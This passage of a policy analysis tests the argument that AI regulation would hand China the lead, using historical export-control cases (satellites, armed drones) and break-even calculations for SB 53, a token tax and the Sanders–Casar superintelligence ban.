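The American share of the market fell, but estimates of the drop differ. Ryan Zelnio, in *The Space Review* (2006), put the share at an average of 83% before 1999 and about 50% afterwards. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents the manufacturers, cited a fall from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. Because that comparison starts four years before the rule, the association's figures, even if correct, don't show how much of the fall came after the rule.

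People who study the industry disagree about the cause. Those who blame the rule point to customers who asked for satellites without American parts, and to licences that took months. Others point out that the telecommunications boom collapsed soon after the rule took effect, a weak euro made European satellites cheaper around 2000, and European manufacturers had merged into stronger companies. Market shares also vary widely from year to year because the world buys so few large satellites. If operators order 20 in a year, one contract is worth five percentage points. American companies won back a good deal of business before Congress relaxed the rule, which suggests that the rule was not the only cause.

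A Commerce Department survey published in 2014 avoids some of these problems because it asked companies which sales they had lost to export controls. They reported roughly $1–2 billion in lost sales between 2009 and 2012, or $250–500 million a year. The companies wanted looser rules, so they had a reason to report high numbers. Even so, the rule seems to have cost the United States real business, though probably less than the fall in market share suggests.

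The rule may have prevented some further help to Chinese rocket makers, but it came too late to keep their rockets unreliable. China's Long March rockets had 75 successful launches in a row between 1996 and 2009. China also learned to build communications satellites and sold one to Nigeria, though that satellite failed in 2008, about eighteen months after launch.

In 2012 the Defense and State Departments advised Congress that most communications satellites could be removed from the weapons list without harming national security. Congress agreed, and the looser rules took effect in November 2014, but the ban on exports to China stayed. A narrower rule from the start could have kept most of the security benefit with fewer lost sales to allies.

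Restraint did change what rivals did in this case, but in the wrong direction. European companies already made satellites, but the rule gave them a reason to replace American parts. The argument that "they will build it anyway" was true but incomplete, because American policy also led them to build more.

### Armed drones

The United States helped found the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among exporting countries, in 1987. Its members are expected to refuse by default to export any missile or drone that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The rule covered large armed drones such as the American Reaper, and for years the United States supplied armed drones only to a few close allies. China never joined the agreement.

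American manufacturers and some officials argued that China would sell drones to the countries that Washington refused. When the Trump administration loosened its drone export policy in 2018, the White House adviser Peter Navarro complained of Chinese copies of American drones on runways in the Middle East. The administration loosened the policy again in 2020 by exempting slower drones from the presumption that exports would be refused.

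China did take many of those customers. Al Jazeera reported in January 2023, using data from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that China had delivered 282 combat drones to 17 countries over the previous decade, while the United States had delivered 12, all to Britain and France.

China wasn't the only seller, and it later lost the lead. The United States had also refused to sell armed drones to Turkey, which then developed its own. The best known, the Bayraktar TB2, carries too little to reach the 500-kilogram limit. In 2024 researchers at CNAS estimated that Turkey had made 65% of international armed drone sales since 2018, China 26% and the United States 8%. These figures count sales agreements, not drones, so they are not directly comparable with the others. They show that the main winner from American limits may have been a NATO ally, which a policy debate about China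 would have missed.

Looser American rules would have won some of these sales. Jordan and the United Arab Emirates both asked Washington for armed drones before they bought Chinese ones. But Chinese drones cost a fraction of the price and came with fewer conditions. Many buyers could not have afforded a Reaper, and Congress would have objected to sales to others because of their human rights records. China would probably have sold fewer drones if the United States had sold more, but it would still have had plenty of customers.

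The United States lost sales and influence over how buyers used their drones, and allied forces could work together less easily. How much influence it lost is uncertain. In January 2020 a drone strike killed 26 cadets at a military academy in Tripoli, and a BBC investigation found that the United Arab Emirates had carried it out with a Chinese drone. American restraint didn't prevent the strike. If the drone had been American, Washington might have stopped the strike, or it might have shared the blame.

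The United States lost drone sales but kept its technical lead, so the harm was mostly commercial and diplomatic. Jordan put its Chinese drones up for sale in 2019, and an American inspector general reported that year that Iraq had only one fully working Chinese drone out of more than ten.

### The two claims compared

| Case | "The rival will do it" | Would US restraint have changed that? | "Restraint will harm us" |
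|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb | True | Probably not, but it might have caused a delay | Untested; York thought the harm would be small |
| Biological weapons | True, in secret | It didn't, though the US also spread false stories | No visible harm, but no war tested it |
| Supersonic airliner | True | No | Some jobs lost, but probably a net saving |
| Satellites | True, mainly of European companies | It encouraged them | True; the size of the loss is disputed |
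| Armed drones | True of China, then even more of Turkey | Looser rules would have won some buyers | Partly true; lost sales and influence |

With biological weapons and the airliner, the rival went ahead but the United States lost little by staying out. Proving that the Soviets would continue, or that Concorde would fly, would not have been enough to show that the United States should do the same.

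An opponent of a rule can also be right that it is harmful but wrong about what the main rival will do. Someone who warned in 1999 that China would take over the satellite market would have been wrong, because most of the lost sales went to Europe, but the rule still cost American companies money.

Five selected cases can illustrate this difference, but they can't show how often the race argument is right. The selection deliberately includes both cases where restraint hurt the side that held back and cases where it didn't, so the proportion of each doesn't show how often restraint does harm. It also includes only technologies that a rival was already building or selling, or soon would be, so the fact that the rival went ahead all five times is no evidence that rivals always do.

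## The argument tested on three proposals

Historians can look up what a rival did after the United States held back. A legislator voting on an AI bill has to compare probabilities instead. A restriction is worth its strategic cost when

(cut in the chance of a catastrophe) × (harm of the catastrophe) > (added chance of losing the lead) × (harm of losing the lead).

Suppose a rule cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point, and a legislator judges that losing the lead to China would be half as bad as the catastrophe. The rule is then worth having if it raises the chance of losing the lead by less than two percentage points. An increase from 20% to 21% would be acceptable, but an increase from 20% to 23% would not.

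The result depends heavily on how bad a Chinese lead would be. Someone who thinks it a tenth as bad as the catastrophe should accept the same rule even if it raises the chance of a Chinese lead by up to ten percentage points, while someone who thinks it five times as bad should accept an increase of only a fifth of a point. Ordinary benefits, such as tax revenue, go on the left side of the comparison, and ordinary costs, such as compliance bills, go on the right.

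A delay in days also has to become a chance of losing. A rough method is to assume, as before, that either country could win by any margin up to some maximum, with every margin equally likely. Then

added chance of losing the lead = delay ÷ (2 × largest possible margin).

Each day of delay adds about 0.14 percentage points to the risk if the largest margin is a year, and about 0.55 if it is three months. The method treats the two countries as evenly matched, but the United States is ahead, so it probably overstates the risk from a short delay.

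### Five questions, in order

1. Does the rule affect the model layer, where companies build AI, or the application layer, where people use it?
2. What does it cost in money and in delay, and does the delay happen once or keep recurring?
3. How long is the American lead, in the same unit?
4. What would China do if the United States adopted the rule?
5. What evidence would show that the claim about this rule is wrong?

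Asking the questions in this order saves work, because if the answer to the second is that a rule causes almost no delay, nobody needs to forecast Chinese politics to judge it.

Someone who says that a rule would hand China the lead should be able to supply the following:

| Question | Data to supply |
|---|---|
| Layer | The clause in the bill that restricts training, release or use |
| Cost | Compliance spending as a share of training costs, and the number of days on which work stops |
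| Lead | An estimate in months, with its date, the tests behind it and a range |
| China's response | Evidence that Chinese developers would keep their pace and have the chips to do so |
| Evidence against | A dated prediction that could turn out false |

The prediction has to be about something people can measure. A six-day delay would never show up in estimates of the lead, which differ from one another by months. An opponent of a reporting rule should therefore predict a more direct effect, for instance that companies will postpone training runs or move a tenth of their researchers to compliance work. An opponent of a long halt can predict how the lead will change, for instance that the best Chinese model will pass the best American one on the US government's tests within 18 months.

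Supporters of a rule need to supply the other half of the calculation, an estimate of how much harm the rule would prevent. Without that estimate, a legislator can work out the break-even point but can't tell whether the rule falls above or below it.

### A disclosure and testing law

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. A Republican draft of a federal law uses much of the same vocabulary. It defines frontier AI frameworks and critical safety incidents, as well as independent verification organisations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Obernolte.

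SB 53 applies to the model layer, but it doesn't limit training or make anyone wait for permission. Scott Alexander roughly estimates that such laws add 1–2% to training costs, but his figure allows for outside audits that SB 53 does not require. At 2%, the conversion used earlier gives a one-time delay of three to six days. Six days is about 2.5% of an eight-month lead, or 5% of a four-month one.

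China's response hardly matters here, because American developers would keep working at nearly the same pace. Chinese developers would have about as much to copy as before and no new opportunity to exploit.

The table shows how much the law would have to reduce the chance of a catastrophe to break even, if losing the lead is half as bad as a catastrophe. It uses the upper estimates of the delays.

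| Assumptions | Delay | Added risk to the lead | Break-even cut in catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs rise 0.2%; margin up to a year | Under 1 day | 0.09 points | 0.04 points |
| Costs rise 2%; margin up to a year | 6 days | 0.8 points | 0.4 points |
| Costs rise 2%; margin up to three months | 6 days | 3.3 points | 1.6 points |
| Costs rise 10%; margin up to three months | 30 days | 16 points | 8 points |

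The first row is probably closest to SB 53, because the leading companies already did much of what it requires. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, the law has to remove only one part in 250 of that risk to outweigh its strategic harm. In the second row, the law has to cut the risk by 0.4 percentage points, which is more than supporters of such laws might expect. That is 4% of a 10% risk but 40% of a 1% risk, and a law that mostly makes companies keep their own promises will not remove 40% of the risk. So someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely has a fair case against the law if the strategic harm is really 2%.

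This case depends on the race argument's second premise, that the rule slows the United States. On the evidence so far, SB 53 barely slows anyone, so the race argument against it fails. Under the pessimistic assumptions in the last row, the argument succeeds, because no reporting law could plausibly cut the risk by eight points. But those assumptions include costs five times Alexander's upper figure, a race that neither country could win by more than three months, and companies that respond to higher costs by training smaller models instead of raising more money.

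Developers could settle much of this by publishing their records of how many people they assigned to comply with the law in 2026 and whether it delayed a training run. An opponent who has those records and doesn't publish them gives legislators a reason to doubt that the burden is heavy.

This verdict does not apply to every testing law. If an outside auditor must approve each model before its developer can use it for further research, every audit interrupts the work. California may be moving towards more outside scrutiny. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed an order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Whether that slows developers will depend on whether they can keep working during the checks.

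### A token tax

AI companies measure use in tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. In 2026, the investor Mark Cuban proposed a levy of less than 50 cents per million tokens. Amodei has also discussed a token tax, according to *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation*, a column by the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which opposes the idea. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, wants an excise tax on new data centres, and OpenAI has suggested that governments may need higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income.

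Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, make the most detailed case for a token tax. Their tax would be a percentage of the customer's bill. It would apply only to final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. The customer's country would collect the tax, even if the model runs elsewhere.

A flat levy and a percentage have very different effects on cheap models:

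| Price per million tokens | Flat levy of 50 cents | 10% tax |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 5% of the price | $1 |
| $2 | 25% of the price | 20 cents |
| 50 cents | 100% of the price | 5 cents |

So Cuban's levy, at its upper limit, would add little to the price of an expensive model but double the price of a cheap one. It would also become a larger share of the price as prices fell. If a $10 price halved every year, 50 cents would be 5% of the price in the first year, 10% in the second and 20% in the third.

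Tokens are not a standard unit, either. Irwin and colleagues point out that different developers' models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and that the count also varies by language. A developer could reduce what it owes under a flat levy by packing more text into each token, and speakers of some languages would pay more than others for the same answer.

#### Effect on the lead

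The tax applies to the application layer, but it can affect the model layer by reducing developers' income. Suppose a company sells tokens at $10, absorbs the whole 50-cent tax, and cuts its training budget by 5%. Under the conversion formula, that causes a one-time delay of 8 to 16 days. The real delay would probably be shorter, because customers would pay part of the tax and investors fund much of the training.

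If the largest possible margin is a year, a delay of 8 to 16 days adds one to two percentage points to the chance of losing the lead. A token tax is not mainly a safety measure, so this risk should be compared with the tax's financial benefit. If losing the lead would cost the country $1 trillion in sales and influence (an invented figure), the expected cost of the added risk is about $11–22 billion. The tax would raise $500 million per quadrillion tokens, so it would have to cover at least 22 quadrillion tokens to match that cost.

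That number is large but not absurd. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month worldwide, but many of those went to free answers, which have no price for a company to raise. The benefit of the tax is also how much better off the country is than if it had raised the same money with another tax, not the revenue itself.

#### The objections of ITIF and the Tax Policy Center

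ITIF's main objection concerns adoption. Companies that use AI more would pay more, and small firms would find the cost harder to absorb than large technology companies would. Ostertag makes the same point about a compute tax and warns that it would raise costs in fields that already depend on AI, such as drug development and fraud detection.

How many firms would give up AI depends on how much they gain from it. If the price rises 5%, a firm should stop using AI only if its gain was less than 5% above its bill. If the price doubles, every firm whose gain was less than twice its bill should stop. Those would mostly be firms doing low-value work in bulk, such as sorting emails or translating product listings. If Jeffrey Ding is right that widespread use of AI matters more than having the best model, a flat levy would do the most damage here. The exemption for business use that Irwin and colleagues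 propose would avoid most of that damage but give up much of the revenue.

ITIF also doubts that governments need the money. Supporters of AI taxes worry that machines will replace workers and so shrink the income that governments tax. ITIF calculates that if workers' share of national income started at 57%, it would have to fall to 52% in one year before tax revenue dropped below the previous year's. For revenue to keep weakening over a decade, the share would have to fall to about 21%. An opponent of the tax built this model, and a government might want to help displaced workers even if its total revenue was rising.

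Gordon and Patel of the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research organisation, raise a different problem in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*. They argue that the aims of slowing AI and raising money conflict. A tax that sharply reduces AI use leaves little to tax, while one that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow AI. They would prefer to tax income from capital more effectively, since much of the gain from AI will probably go to investors. They add that a tax on windfall profits would leave the incentive to use AI intact, but that such profits are hard to identify and may be years away.

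Gordon and Patel's point weakens the race argument against this tax. If a token tax raises a lot of money because people keep using AI, it isn't doing much to help China. If it drives people away from AI, it raises little money, and Congress has a reason to repeal it whatever China does.

#### Chinese models and the verdict

Since a tax on sales also applies to Chinese companies, a flat levy would raise the prices of their cheap models by the largest percentage. Suppose an American model costs $10 and a Chinese one costs 50 cents. The American model is 20 times as expensive before a 50-cent levy and 10.5 times as expensive after it, which makes the American model easier to sell.

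But a firm that runs a downloaded model on its own computers buys no tokens, so it may owe nothing. Irwin and colleagues would make cloud companies check how many tokens a model processes, but they list self-hosted models as an unsolved problem. Since most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, a badly enforced levy could push American firms towards them.

Whether the race argument holds here depends on the third premise, that the slowing is large compared with the lead, and that in turn depends on prices. If the levy is 5% of the price, it delays the leading developers by about two weeks at most, and the race argument is weak. If it is 100% of the price, it could noticeably reduce adoption, but it still does little to slow frontier research, because frontier developers charge far more than 50 cents for their best models.

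In the pessimistic case, prices keep falling, the levy stays at 50 cents, and firms switch to downloaded Chinese models. The race argument would then have real force, though mainly as a claim about lost sales and productivity. Congress could prevent most of this by setting the levy as a percentage instead of a flat amount. There would still be a case for taxing capital income instead, but it doesn't depend on any claim about China.

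### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced this bill on September 23, 2026. It would do much more than the slogan "pause" suggests.

The Sanders bill would permanently ban anyone in the United States from building or deploying superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or one that could plan and bring about humanity's destruction or loss of power. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold, also covering systems that merely match people across a broad range of tasks.

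The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model publicly, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

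#### A ban on existing models?

The bill also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which may matter more than the pause. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the text lists six, including the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call also lists deceiving humans and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

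The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can already hack into computers and automate research. Reason, a libertarian magazine, concludes that the bill would outlaw the models that leading laboratories are developing now, but Casar said that it would not pause all AI systems. A court might read the clause more narrowly than Reason does, but a company whose executives risk prison for reckless violations would probably follow the broader reading rather than wait for a ruling.

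A pause in training would leave American companies with their current models, which they could sell, improve in small ways and use for defence. A ban on possession could force them to withdraw those models, and China would then take the lead immediately.

#### The pause and the lead

Even under the milder reading, the delay would be much longer than the lead. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. It opened a year later and issued its central mortgage-lending rules in January 2013, two and a half years after the law. A department that absorbed existing government testers might move faster, but the pause could also last longer if a president or Senate delayed appointments.

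Estimates published in 2026 put the American lead at no more than about eight months. In Li Gan's model of a follower that copies much of its progress, a country six months behind needs a year to catch up with a leader that has stopped. A 30-month pause would last a year and a half longer than that. A chip shortage might slow Chinese developers further, but it would be rash to count on it to hold them back for that long.

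After the pause, a company would still lose time with every new model if it had to stop work while the department considered its plans. The permanent ban would also leave the final step to China alone, unless China agreed to give it up as well.

#### The sponsors' answer on China

The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. The September 3 press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, also lists coordination with allies and export controls as ways to prevent superintelligence from being developed anywhere. But the American pause would start whether or not any other country agreed to pause.

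In Cappelletti's story for the Associated Press, Sanders responded to the problem of China by pointing to the Cold War. Ronald Reagan, he said, "had to sit down with Gorbachev, a communist, and work out a nuclear treaty". He also urged President Trump to negotiate limits with Xi Jinping. Casar acknowledged that some people object to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. His reply is a good answer to companies that want to regulate themselves, but it doesn't address what China would do.

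Reagan's example supports an agreement more than it supports this bill. In 1983 the United States began to deploy new medium-range missiles in Europe while offering to give them up if the Soviet Union removed its own. The 1987 treaty eliminated both sides' medium-range missiles and let each side inspect the other. The equivalent in AI would be an American offer to pause if China did too, with inspectors in both countries' data centres.

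Some people who want strict regulation make a similar objection. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called for an AI agency in Senate testimony in 2023, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, even for years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral.

#### What decides the result

The second and third premises clearly hold for this bill, because it would slow the United States by more than its lead over China. The result therefore depends on the first premise, about what China would do. If China continues, the United States is more likely to lose its lead, and the halt also prevents less harm, because a Chinese laboratory may cause the catastrophe instead.

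Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe without the halt is 20%, with 15 percentage points from American systems and 5 from Chinese ones. Suppose also that losing the lead would be half as bad as a catastrophe.

| | China continues | China also halts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe from American systems | 0% | 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe from Chinese systems | 15% | 1% |
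| Total cut in catastrophe risk | 5 points | 18 points |
| Added chance of losing the lead | 60 points | 0 points |
| Cut needed to break even | 30 points | 0 points |

The Chinese risk rises to 15% in the first column because Chinese laboratories would now be the ones at the frontier. Added together, the two results put the halt 25 points behind if China continues and 18 points ahead if it stops. An immediate halt is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that China joins is above 58%. The talks so far do not support a figure that high, since they have produced a dialogue and a channel for incidents but no limit on development. An offer to halt together would keep the possible gain without the risk of halting while China continues.

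Pessimism about China makes the case against the bill stronger. If a Chinese lead would be as bad as the catastrophe, the break-even cut in the first column rises to 60 points, three times the total risk.

Pessimism about AI, by contrast, favors a halt, but it may not be enough to justify one. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who supports the bill, thinks an "existential catastrophe" is the most likely outcome of the present path. Suppose the risk is 80%, with 60 points from American systems and 20 from Chinese ones. If the Chinese share rises to 60 points when the Americans stop, the total falls by 20 points, less than the 30 needed to justify the halt.

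A supporter of the halt can reach a different verdict in two ways. The first is to argue that losing the lead is much less bad than extinction. If it is a tenth as bad, the halt needs to cut the risk by only six points and passes easily. The fourth premise, about which harm is greater, then decides the result. The second is to argue that China would take much longer to build dangerous systems without American models to copy, and that researchers would use the time to make them safer. If this brought the total risk down to 40%, the halt would pass even if a Chinese lead were half as bad as the catastrophe. Both positions are reasonable, but a supporter has to defend one of them openly rather than say only that AI is dangerous.

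#### A narrower ban

The bill is unlikely to pass, and in November Casar called for a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement. That ban would slow AI progress instead of stopping it. METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

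If a ban returned American developers to the earlier pace while Chinese developers kept the faster one, an eight-month lead would shrink by half a month every month, leaving two months after a year. If half of Chinese progress came from copying American work, five months would be left. Congress could therefore pass a one-year ban of this kind while the government negotiated with China, and let it lapse if the talks failed. That would use up much of the lead, but far less than the full bill would.

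The strategic disadvantage of the narrower ban would depend on how it was drafted. Reason found that the original bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. When an interviewer asked Casar how the narrower ban would work, he pointed to that bill. If the narrower ban copied the bill's clause on precursor traits, companies could not even possess a model capable of automating AI research, and the strategic disadvantage would again be close to that of a halt.
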